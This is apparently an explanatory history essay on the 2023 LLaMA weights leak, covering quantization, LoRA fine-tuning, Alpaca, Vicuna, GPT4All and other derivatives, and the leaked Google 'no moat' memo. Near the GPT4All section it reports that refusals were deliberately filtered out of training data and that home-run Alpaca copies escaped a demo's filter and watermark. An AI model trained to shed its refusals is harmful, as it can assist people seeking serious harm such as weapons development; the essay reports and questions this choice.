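Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the files were authentic or where they had come from. Its statement, quoted at length in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, did not deny the leak. It acknowledged only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", although they had succeeded, and said that the company's release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies that users had uploaded, calling them an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". That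 complaint would make little sense if the files were fake.

### The first week's arguments

Vice called this the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Presser was pleased and, unlike llamanon, said so under his own name. He wrote on his download page that "power to the people" was an overused trope, but that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. His argument is close to Levy's first tenet, about access to computers.

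He did not hold it unconditionally, however. He expected that releasing such models might become dangerous within the next ten years. When people asked whether he would want strangers experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, he answered, "No, but we're not there yet." He recalled that people had also called the full version of GPT-2 dangerous in 2019, yet it had done no large-scale harm. In the interview he added that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. He could imagine automated phone calls that tricked grandmothers out of their bank details, but he thought that benefits such as a personal tutor for every child would outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. He offered no calculation for that figure. GPT-2 is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because LLaMA was a much better model, which was why he wanted it.

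Presser also argued that his own opinion hardly mattered, since the torrent would stay available and determined hackers could get LLaMA without him. This is true of determined hackers, but it doesn't fit well with his satisfaction at having helped thousands of people download it. He had reason to be proud of the mirror only if it made a difference, and in that case he was partly responsible for what less determined people did with the model.

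Di Ferrante told The Verge that open systems were "a net good" because they prevented a monopoly in which only OpenAI and companies like it could offer complex models. That is a good reason to want capable open models, but a leak is a poor way to prevent such a monopoly. Meta's licence still banned commercial use, so a start-up that built a rival to ChatGPT on the leaked weights would have risked a lawsuit. Presser warned people not to be surprised if Meta's lawyers contacted them once they started charging money. The leak did more for researchers and hobbyists, who could now study and alter a strong model on their own machines.

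The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish expected "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and blamed Meta for sharing the models so freely. As a counterpoint, The Verge quoted a blog post by the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, yet there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count students cheating with ChatGPT or websites filling up with machine-written spam as malicious use. Their evidence also came from before the leak, when companies offered the best models through their own websites and could block abusers, so it was limited evidence about a model like LLaMA that anyone could download.

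In the 6 March issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark, who had helped found the AI company Anthropic, warned that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each additional one in wide circulation was another chance for someone to discover "a genuinely dangerous feature". He described a race to the bottom, from tight control of models towards none, and thought Facebook was using open access to stand out from its competitors.

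Chris Meserole, who ran an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". He said most of the public still couldn't easily use it, while any malicious person who went looking could. He had a point about who benefits first when access depends on ignoring the rules, because a scammer will use leaked files that a careful university lab may refuse to touch. But many hobbyists and researchers also rushed to download LLaMA that weekend, and a commenter on Slashdot argued that anyone with bad intentions would have lied on the application form.

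Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, by then a nonprofit laboratory, objected to the leak because she was concerned about trust between companies and the academics with whom they share their work. She told The Verge that Meta had made a good-faith attempt to share its research within its legal and ethical obligations, and that failing to respect such attempts would "make it harder for people to release things". Her objection did not assume that LLaMA was dangerous, and her role at EleutherAI made it unlikely that she was motivated by a dislike of open models.

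Gated releases depend on recipients keeping their word, and a company that expects a leak has reason to approve fewer people or keep its next model on its own servers. That would hurt researchers outside the big companies, whom Presser said he wanted to help. He was thinking about LLaMA, while Biderman was thinking about models that companies had not yet decided whether to share. Meta said it would not give up its open research practices, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*. That was some evidence against Biderman's prediction, but it came from only one company in the first week, and outsiders rarely hear about the models that a more cautious laboratory withholds.

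## What people built on LLaMA in the months after the leak

Most people who downloaded LLaMA on the first weekend of March 2023 couldn't run it, and those who could had a model that continued text instead of answering questions. Outsiders solved both problems within about two weeks. They shrank the weights until the smaller models fit on a laptop, and they fine-tuned them for a few hundred dollars, mostly on answers written by OpenAI's models. The techniques already existed, and at least one of the best-known projects, Stanford's Alpaca, didn't need the leak.

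### Shrinking the weights

On 10 March, a week after the 4chan post, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a computer's main processor, without the data-centre chips that Meta's sample code was written for. His stated goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook by storing each weight in 4 bits. He had started writing the program's underlying library the previous September and had already written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model.

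Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the 16 Meta used shrinks the largest LLaMA model, which has 65.2 billion weights, from 130 gigabytes to about 33. The smallest model shrinks to a little over 3 gigabytes.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, which is very few for numbers that vary as much as weights do. llama.cpp therefore divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one extra number, the scale, for each block. It stores each weight as a small whole number, then multiplies that number by the scale to recover an approximation of the weight. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.14 and the scale is 0.02. A weight of 0.053 is 2.65 times the scale, so the program stores it as 3 and reads it back as 0.06. Rounding never changes a weight in this block by more than 0.01. If the whole model shared one scale, a single unusually large weight would make the scale so large that most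 of the other weights would round to zero.

The scales take up space too. In the first version, each scale used 32 bits, or one extra bit per weight, which brought the 65B model to about 41 gigabytes. A later version used 16 bits per scale, which reduced the total to about 37 gigabytes.

Rounding every weight makes the model slightly worse, and people working on llama.cpp measured the damage with perplexity, a test of how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model does about as well as if it had narrowed each token down to six equally likely candidates, so lower is better. At 16 bits the 7B model scored 5.91. Storing the weights in 8 bits made almost no difference, and the basic 4-bit format raised the figure to 6.16, which means that the model gave the correct token about 4% less probability on average. A later experiment with more elaborate formats went down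 to 2 bits:

| Model | Bits per weight, before overhead | File size (GB) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 13.0 | 5.91 |
| 7B | 4 | 4.2 | 6.14 |
| 7B | 3 | 3.45 | 6.36 |
| 7B | 2 | 2.65 | 8.36 |
| 13B | 4 | 8.0 | 5.30 |
| 13B | 3 | 6.45 | 5.51 |
| 13B | 2 | 4.95 | 6.74 |

When memory is limited, a larger model stored at lower precision is therefore usually better than a smaller one. The 13B model at 3 bits takes up half as much space as the 7B model at 16 bits and predicts text better. This no longer holds at 2 bits, where the 13B model is both bigger and worse than the 7B model at 4 bits.

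Quantization also made the model faster, because the computer reads all the weights from memory for every token, and smaller weights take less time to read. In one test, the 7B model took 127 milliseconds per token at 16 bits and 55 milliseconds, or about 18 tokens a second, at 4 bits.

Simon Willison described the first few days in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* (simonw, 2023). He got the 7B model running on his laptop the night after llama.cpp came out and the 13B model the next morning, and wrote that he had expected to wait a few more years for this. On 12 March, Artem Andreenko ran the 7B model at about ten seconds per token on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, with 4 gigabytes of memory. The next day, Anish Thite ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A hundred-token answer would have taken about 17 minutes on the Raspberry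 Pi and 43 on the phone, which was too slow for practical use, but the laptop was fast enough.

### Training a small addition to the model

A quantized LLaMA was still a base model, so people had to fine-tune it to make it follow instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning needs much more memory than running a model, partly because the usual training method keeps two running averages for every weight it adjusts. At four bytes each, these averages alone would take about 54 gigabytes for the smallest LLaMA.

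Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it at Microsoft for models the size of GPT-3. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. Where ordinary fine-tuning would change a matrix *W*, LoRA keeps *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W* + *BA*

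If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, where *r* is a small number called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 as its example. At that rank, *B* and *A* together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trained values, 256 times fewer than *W*. Every entry of *B* is zero when training starts, so *BA* is also zero and the model initially behaves as it did before.

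However, *BA* can change a matrix's output in only *r* independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that this would be enough, because adapting a trained model to a new task should require a much simpler change than training it. In their tests, LoRA did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better, and on GPT-3 a rank of one or two was sometimes enough. LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

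The savings were just as useful for LLaMA. The 7B model has 32 layers, and people commonly trained rank-8 additions to two matrices in each. These additions total 4.2 million numbers, about 0.06% of the model's size, and fit in a file small enough to email.

Such a file contains *A* and *B* but none of Meta's weights, and it can't produce text without them. Whoever downloads it adds *BA* to their own copy of *W*. People could therefore publish a fine-tuned LLaMA without distributing LLaMA itself, although Meta's licence also restricted what recipients did with anything they built from the model. By the middle of March, the leak had given anyone access to the weights needed to use these files.

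Teams that had changed all the weights could do something similar by publishing the difference between their model and Meta's. *Koala*, the download page for a Berkeley chatbot, offers a "weights diff against the base LLaMA", which users add to the original. This kept Meta's weights out of the download but saved no space, because a difference file is as large as the model.

### Alpaca and its home-made copy

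Stanford researchers published *Alpaca*, the first influential fine-tuned version of LLaMA, on 13 March (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They wanted an instruction-following model that universities could study, since the good ones all belonged to companies. They began with 175 human-written instructions and answers from an earlier project called self-instruct. They showed some of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model and asked it to write more, which produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500. Training the 7B LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

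Five of the authors, all students, then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised Taori and colleagues and impressed many other people, but it is weaker than it sounds. With only 179 comparisons, the true win rate could have been anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The test also covered only single questions, mostly everyday tasks such as writing emails, where a fluent answer looks like a good one. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca made things up noticeably often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the city has not been the capital since 1974.

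They released the data and the code, and put the model behind an online demo. The demo filtered out harmful content and added a watermark, a statistical pattern that helps others recognise machine-written text. They acknowledged that people could get around both measures by training their own version, and later took the demo down because of hosting costs and the filter's shortcomings.

Eric Wang published the working code for *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) on 14 March, the day after Stanford announced Alpaca. The code repeated Alpaca's training with LoRA and took under five hours on a single consumer graphics card. People who ran the resulting model at home did not have to use Stanford's filter or its watermark.

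Wang didn't run a formal test. A later version of the project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *Alpaca-LoRA* reproduces, shows answers from the two Alpacas and text-davinci-003 side by side. Two of the examples suggest a wider gap between the Alpacas and OpenAI's model than the 90–89 score does. Asked about the king of France in 2019, both Alpacas named Emmanuel Macron, while OpenAI's model answered that France is a republic. Only OpenAI's model wrote a correct program to print the first ten Fibonacci numbers; Stanford's program prints eleven numbers and Wang's prints one. Wang's model found five good rhymes for "shock", while Stanford's offered "pop" and "snock". A handful of examples can't rank the models, but Wang's copy doesn't look any worse than Stanford's original.

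### Chatbots trained on ChatGPT's answers

The next projects used more data and, in some cases, real conversations. On 30 March, LMSYS, a group of students and professors from Berkeley and several other universities, announced Vicuna. They fine-tuned the 13B LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Training took a day on eight A100s. Vicuna could handle 2,048 tokens, four times as many as Alpaca, so it could keep track of longer conversations. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), training cost about $300, or $140 for a 7B version, because they rented chips at a discount on the condition that the cloud company could reclaim them at any time.

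Vicuna became famous for having "90%* ChatGPT quality", with an asterisk leading to a note that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific". LMSYS had used GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, to write 80 questions in eight categories. For each question, it gave GPT-4 the answers from Vicuna and one other chatbot and asked for scores out of ten. These are the totals:

| Opponent | Opponent's score | Vicuna's score |
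|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Google Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The headline figure of 92% comes from dividing 638 by 693. It compares total marks and doesn't mean that Vicuna could do 92% of what ChatGPT could do. GPT-4 marked generously. Even untuned LLaMA, which hadn't learned to answer questions, averaged 6.4 out of ten and got 74% of Vicuna's total. Vicuna's total also varied between 638 and 704 depending on which model it was compared with, although its answers presumably stayed the same. A fairer summary is that GPT-4 judged Vicuna's answer to be as good as ChatGPT's or better on 45% of the questions. LMSYS warned that GPT-4 was not very good at marking code and mathematics, and Vicuna was also bad at both.

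Another Berkeley group released Koala on 3 April. It was also a 13B model, trained partly on shared ChatGPT conversations and partly on public data sets. About a hundred crowd workers compared its answers to real users' questions with ChatGPT's, and rated Koala's at least as highly in a little over half of cases. Human judges are a better check on a chatbot than another chatbot is, but crowd workers deciding quickly between two confident answers can easily miss a factual error.

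The company Nomic AI built GPT4All in late March. Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues report in *GPT4All* that they collected about a million question-and-answer pairs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo between 20 and 26 March, cut these to 437,605, and used LoRA to train the 7B LLaMA on them. The final training run took eight hours and cost about $100. Including failed attempts, they spent about $800 on computing and $500 on OpenAI's service. They also released a 4-bit version that ran on an ordinary computer.

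GPT4All had lower perplexity than one of the Alpaca-LoRA models on a set of human-written answers, which means it was better at predicting those answers. This is only weak evidence about whether its own answers were right, and the GPT4All report calls the evaluation "in no way exhaustive".

In a longer paper that November, also titled *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) explained that they had removed examples where GPT-3.5-Turbo refused to answer. They did this partly to avoid such refusals in their own model, complaining that GPT-4 turned down a wide variety of requests with a stock phrase about being an AI language model. As a result, their model learned OpenAI's way of answering without its refusals. They accepted that an unfiltered model might help people do harm, and mentioned biological weapons, but judged that leaving the technology to a few secretive companies was worse.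 They offered little argument for this judgment. The risk was probably small at the time, given how badly these models did on factual questions.

### OpenAssistant

All these projects used output from OpenAI's models for some or all of their examples, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using that output to develop competing models. OpenAssistant, organised by the nonprofit LAION, asked volunteers to write the examples instead. More than 13,500 people took part, writing questions, playing the assistant, and ranking one another's replies, with points and leaderboards to motivate them. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) published the resulting dataset in April in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. It contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. About 5% of the messages were synthetic, and a small number of enthusiasts wrote a large share of the rest. Of the contributors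 surveyed, 89% were men, and the median age was 26.

The project fine-tuned several base models on this data, including the 33B LLaMA, which most people outside Meta called 30B. One version was trained directly on the conversations. A second also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this stage, another model, trained on the volunteers' rankings, scored the chatbot's answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had used the same general method for ChatGPT, but here it helped on some tests and not on others. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this was because they had trained the scoring model on answers written by people rather than by the chatbot.

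The scores varied a great deal from test to test:

| Test | OpenAssistant LLaMA-30B | With RLHF | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating, using Vicuna's method | 979 | 1,068 | 1,110 |
| OpenAI Evals (a mixed set of tasks) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a 42-point gap means the RLHF version should beat ChatGPT about 44% of the time. On programming problems, where a computer checks whether the code works, ChatGPT solved almost five times as many.

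### What the fine-tuning changed

The same gap between style and ability shows up when someone gives all these models the same tests. Anand and colleagues did so with seven of the benchmarks that Meta had used to compare LLaMA with GPT-3. These are the average scores, next to those of the LLaMA model that each project started from:

| Model | Average score | Original LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 62.5 | 61.0 |
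| Alpaca-LoRA 7B | 62.8 | 61.0 |
| GPT4All 7B | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| Koala 13B | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT4All-Snoozy 13B | 65.3 | 63.0 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 75.7 | – |

Alpaca tied with text-davinci-003 in the students' blind test but was 13 points behind it here. Fine-tuning had raised the scores GPT-4 gave Vicuna by about a third, yet Vicuna's average here barely changed. Anand and colleagues measured the 13B LLaMA at 68.5 on BoolQ, where Meta had reported 78.1, so the testing methods must have differed and the absolute numbers need some care. The comparison between models should still be sound.

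These are multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, and they don't measure how helpful a model is or how clearly it writes. Fine-tuning did improve the models, because a chatbot that answers a question is far more useful than a base model that replies with three more questions, even if both have the same knowledge. But most of the models' knowledge came from Meta's training run, and a few hours of training on ChatGPT's answers gave them its style without much of its knowledge or reasoning. A study of imitation training that May, by some of Koala's makers, reached much the same conclusion. It appeared too late to influence the leaked Google memo, which had cited several of these projects earlier that month.

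### Which projects needed the leak

Stanford's Alpaca team had access to LLaMA through Meta's approval process. They asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights, and their data and code contained nothing that Meta had restricted. Alpaca would very probably have come out the same week without the leak.

Wang's code, by contrast, fetched LLaMA from an unofficial copy on Hugging Face, under the name decapoda-research, which anyone could download without filling in Meta's form. He knew this was awkward. The to-do list in *Alpaca-LoRA* ended with "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!"

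It is harder to tell where the other projects got their weights. Anand and colleagues counted GPT4All among the "grassroots efforts" that followed the leak, but wrote that they had started from "an instance of LLaMA 7B" without saying where they got it. Vicuna and Koala were university projects whose members could have requested the weights from Meta, and both teams told users that LLaMA's licence still applied. LMSYS didn't explain in its Vicuna announcement how it got the weights. OpenAssistant's volunteers compared their models with a 65B LLaMA from another unofficial Hugging Face upload, but this doesn't show which copy they trained on.

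llama.cpp contained no weights at all. Gerganov published a program, and users had to find the model themselves. Some of them had Meta's permission, but a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook would have attracted far less interest if only approved researchers could use it.

The leak therefore mattered more for letting other people use these models than for making them. A small LoRA file is useful only to someone who has the base model. Without the leak, only the few thousand researchers whom Meta had approved could have used Alpaca-LoRA, and many of them had access to better hardware anyway. Because the weights were circulating, hobbyists could try each new version within hours and build on it. GPT4All's code received more than 20,000 stars on GitHub (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) in its first week, and several hundred people came to an event in New York three days after its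 release.

### Rebuilding LLaMA without Meta's licence

Many of these users wanted to build products, which Meta's licence prohibited. Nomic AI responded by repeating its training on GPT-J, an older, commercially usable model from people connected with EleutherAI. The result, GPT4All-J, averaged about 58 on the seven tests, compared with 60.3 for the original GPT4All. Nomic went back to LLaMA for its next model, Snoozy, because LLaMA was better. Switching to GPT-J had also solved only part of the legal problem, since the training examples still came from OpenAI.

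A clean alternative needed both an unrestricted base model and examples written by people. The software company Databricks combined them on 12 April in the second version of Dolly, which it trained on about 15,000 examples written by its employees. OpenAssistant also combined them in a model based on EleutherAI's 12-billion-weight Pythia. Neither was very good, because good examples couldn't make up for a poor base model. Dolly averaged 58.4 on the seven tests, and OpenAssistant's Pythia model scored 0.10 on OpenAI Evals, where its LLaMA model scored 0.52. Part of that gap is due to the models' different sizes, but Pythia 12B was also weaker than the 7B LLaMA in Anand and colleagues' tests.

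Other groups therefore set out to build a new LLaMA. Meta had trained the original on publicly available text and listed the sources and their proportions in its paper, so outsiders could collect similar text and train a model of the same design without the leaked weights. But they needed money and hardware. Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to train the 7B model, which would cost $160,000 to $330,000 at two to four dollars an hour, more than a thousand times as much as fine-tuning Vicuna 7B.

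RedPajama, led by the cloud-computing company Together with several universities and nonprofits, did the first part. On 17 April, less than eight weeks after Meta's announcement, it published a data set of about 1.2 trillion tokens that followed LLaMA's recipe. The group then used a US government supercomputer to train its own models. It released a 3-billion-weight model and an unfinished 7-billion-weight model in early May, then the finished version of the larger model in early June.

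OpenLLaMA came from Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, two of the Berkeley researchers behind Koala. They trained on RedPajama's data but copied LLaMA's design more closely, so that their weights could replace Meta's in existing software. They released a partly trained 7B model at the start of May and finished 7B and 13B models in June. In their own tests, these did about as well as the originals. Unlike LLaMA's, the first versions' tokenizer merged consecutive spaces into one, which made them nearly useless for writing code in languages where indentation matters.

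The tools people had made for LLaMA worked on the rebuilds with little change. *ggml versions of OpenLLaMa 7B* offers the finished 7B model, trained on a trillion tokens, in 4-, 5- and 8-bit files for llama.cpp. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. In a project listed by Ecosyste.ms, a programmer adapted Wang's recipe to RedPajama's 7B model and trained it in just over three hours on a home computer.

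Outsiders took about three months from the leak to produce an unrestricted equivalent of the smaller LLaMAs. Independent models arrived at about the same time. MosaicML released MPT-7B in early May, and a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-7B a few weeks later. The two models averaged 64.8 and 65.2 on Anand and colleagues' tests, ahead of the 7B LLaMA's 61.0. Neither RedPajama nor OpenLLaMA built a 65B version, but Falcon also came in a 40-billion-weight size. In Kilcher and colleagues' comparison, that version scored 72.3 on a similar set of tests, against 67.2 for the 65B LLaMA.

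This makes the leak look less important to the supply of open models than it seemed in March, since businesses that needed a legal base model had several by June. The leak still helped the rebuilds, though. The hobbyists' enthusiasm showed companies and funders that many people wanted to run such models, and their work meant the rebuilds had software and users on the day they came out. It is hard to know how much longer the rebuilds would have taken if LLaMA had stayed with approved researchers.

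### What is still in use

On 11 March 2023, Willison predicted that unless Meta relaxed the licence, LLaMA would mainly serve as proof that people could run language models at home. He was roughly right. Meta offered its successor, Llama 2, for download in July 2023, and LMSYS had moved Vicuna to it by August. As of December 2026, hardly anyone has a practical reason to run the original LLaMA or its first descendants. Nomic had stopped competing to train better models well before then. It turned GPT4All into an application for running other people's models, and the application had more than 50,000 monthly users by August 2023.

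LMSYS's work on evaluating chatbots stayed in use longer than its own chatbot did. In May 2023 the group launched Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. It became one of the best-known rankings of language models, and large companies began advertising their places on it.

llama.cpp has lasted best of all. Its developers added support for graphics chips, phones and models that process images. In August 2023 they introduced GGUF, a format that packs a model's weights and settings into one file and is now a common way of distributing quantized models. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio use llama.cpp to run models on people's own computers. By May 2026 it had more than 109,000 stars on GitHub. Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face that February, and version 1.1.0 came out on 26 November. The program that he wrote for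 a model Meta had tried to keep among researchers now runs open-weight models from Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, as well as gpt-oss, which OpenAI published itself.

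## The leaked Google memo and how its predictions fared, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, a Google engineer told his colleagues that the company was losing to the outside developers working on LLaMA. His memo, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", leaked a month later. A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. He predicted that outsiders would soon match whatever Google and OpenAI built, and that customers would then stop paying for it. By late 2026, developers of open-weight models were matching the leading companies within months, but customers were still paying OpenAI and Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year.

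### How the memo became public

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, published the memo on 4 May 2023. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) explained that an anonymous person had shared it on a public Discord server and let them republish it. They had verified that it came from a researcher at Google. They said they disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they had asked, and promised subscribers a separate reply.

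The next day Bloomberg named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), the Bloomberg article that Fortune carried, reports that he had posted the memo on an internal system in early April and that colleagues had shared it thousands of times. Sernau didn't respond to Bloomberg, and Google's spokesperson wouldn't comment on the contents.

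The whole memo can't date from early April, because the timeline at the end has an entry for 15 April, about OpenAssistant. But Sernau also wrote that "barely a month" had passed since the LLaMA leak, which fits early April, so he probably kept adding to the document after posting it. Some other dates are wrong. He put GPT4All on 25 March, a day before Nomic finished collecting its training data, and Vicuna on 19 March, although the web address he gave for Vicuna's announcement contains the date 30 March. Bloomberg also made an error, dating the LLaMA leak to February.

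The memo's wrong date for Vicuna affects its argument because it makes progress seem to be speeding up. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, describes a chart that Sernau adapted from LMSYS's announcement. It shows each chatbot's score from GPT-4 as a percentage of ChatGPT's score. The 13B LLaMA got 68%, Alpaca 76% and Vicuna 92%, just short of the 93% for Bard, Google's own chatbot. Sernau labelled LLaMA and Alpaca as two weeks apart, and Alpaca and Vicuna as one week apart. Both gaps were 17 days, counting from Meta's announcement of LLaMA and using the right date for Vicuna.

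The percentages are also less direct than they look, because GPT-4 compared each chatbot only with Vicuna. LLaMA's 68% of ChatGPT's score appears to come from multiplying its score relative to Vicuna (74%) by Vicuna's score relative to ChatGPT (92%).

Many readers were still impressed. Willison called the memo the most interesting piece of writing about language models he had seen in a while. The Next Platform, a trade publication, compared the expected spread of open models to the Protestant Reformation and concluded that outsiders were much further along in training AI than it had thought.

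Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, disagreed with the memo's conclusions, though he hadn't read it in detail. He discussed it that July with Nilay Patel (2023), in *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*. "I think that memo was real," he said, as quoted by Roth in *That Google memo about having ‘no moat’ in AI was real*. Google and DeepMind had made many of the field's breakthroughs, and he expected them to make the next ones too. This doesn't answer Sernau's point that competitors would copy each breakthrough, but it does suggest that Google could stay ahead by continuing to produce new ones. Hassabis also worried that people who could never build a powerful model might adapt someone else's to do harm.

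### What Sernau claimed

His argument consists of several claims that don't depend on one another, and some held up much better than others:

1. Cheap updates accumulate. Anyone can fine-tune a model for about $100, other people can build on the result, and the model keeps improving without a new training run.
2. Fast work on small models beats slow work on large ones.
3. Nobody will pay for a restricted model when a free one is about as good.
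4. Individuals can ignore licences that companies have to obey.
5. Control over how people use language models "is a fiction", because anyone whom one company turns away can download another model.
6. Meta gained the most from the leak of its own model, since people all over the world were now improving it for nothing.

Sernau also thought Google couldn't keep its methods secret, because its researchers kept leaving for competitors. He wanted the company to publish the weights of some small models and lead the open developers instead of ignoring them.

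He wrote that these developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. But the $100 covered only the last step of training. Meta had already paid for the base model, and OpenAI had paid for the models whose answers most of these projects copied.

### Whether cheap updates add up

Sernau's case for accumulation rested on LoRA. He pointed out that although each LoRA correction has a low rank, the sum of many can have a high one. Adding *k* corrections of rank *r* gives a total rank of at most *kr*, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns could in principle change in every direction after 512 corrections of rank 8.

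However, rank limits only the form a change can take. A model can't learn facts that its training examples don't contain, and a later correction can undo part of an earlier one. The models in Sernau's own chart weren't an example of accumulation either, because LMSYS trained Vicuna from the original LLaMA, not from Alpaca.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues published the best early test, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, later in May 2023. They cited the memo as an example of the belief they were testing. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens. Most of these came from ShareGPT, and the rest came from a public data set and Discord servers where people talked to ChatGPT bots.

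About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated the best imitation model's answer as equal or better about 70% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues were surprised by how good the answers seemed, so they also gave the models tests with known answers in general knowledge, factual recall and programming. Training on more of ChatGPT's conversations didn't improve the results of these tests and sometimes made them worse, while starting from a larger base model improved them.

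The scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, show both the failure and an exception to it:

| Model | No imitation | Trained on varied ChatGPT conversations | Trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The last column shows the results of training on about 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. This training closed almost two thirds of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT, so imitation can teach a narrow skill with little data. But training on the varied conversations, which was supposed to pass on ChatGPT's general abilities, lowered both models' scores.

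The crowd workers had been responding largely to style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the original LLaMA to 98% for that imitation model. One imitation model explained a machine-learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, but the explanation was entirely wrong.

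The study had limits. ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would have inflated its scores. Gudibande and colleagues tried only the simplest kind of imitation, and they left coding out of the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge it. But the result fits the benchmark scores of Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala, which were barely higher than the original LLaMA's.

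Gudibande and colleagues also expected companies with much better base models to keep their moat, and companies that only fine-tuned someone else's model to be easy to copy. They added that if two groups had equally good base models, either could cheaply imitate the other's behaviour. Open developers therefore needed someone to pay for better base models.

### Small models against large ones

Sernau thought that giant models were slowing Google down and that a full retraining threw away everyone's improvements. The developers who later caught up with the leading companies mostly used the large training runs he had warned against. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about ten times as many as the largest LLaMA. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, over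 forty times as many as the largest LLaMA.

He was right that small models would become much more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o with about a sixth as many weights as Meta's largest model of the time. But Alibaba had trained it from scratch on 18 trillion tokens, using Meta's original approach of training a modest-sized model for a long time. The result owed little to stacking $100 updates.

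Smaller models still perform worse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that fits on one graphics chip 23 points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one server 10 points below.

Google eventually did part of what Sernau recommended. It publishes the weights of its small Gemma models and keeps its more capable Gemini models on its own servers. This lets Google both drive innovation and control it to some extent, though Sernau had written that it couldn't do both.

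### How far behind open models are

Sernau expected open models to overtake closed ones, by which he meant models that people could use only through the developer's servers. As of December 2026, open models had come close but had not done so. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. Its estimate for the first five months of 2026 was four months.

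Epoch's method is fairly generous to open models. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples drawn from the benchmark data. If Epoch requires a higher score outright, the lag for 2026 grows to six months.

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the firm that had published the memo, asked a different question. They divided the history of language models into three periods and measured how long open models took to match an early leading model in each. They conclude that the time has halved with each period:

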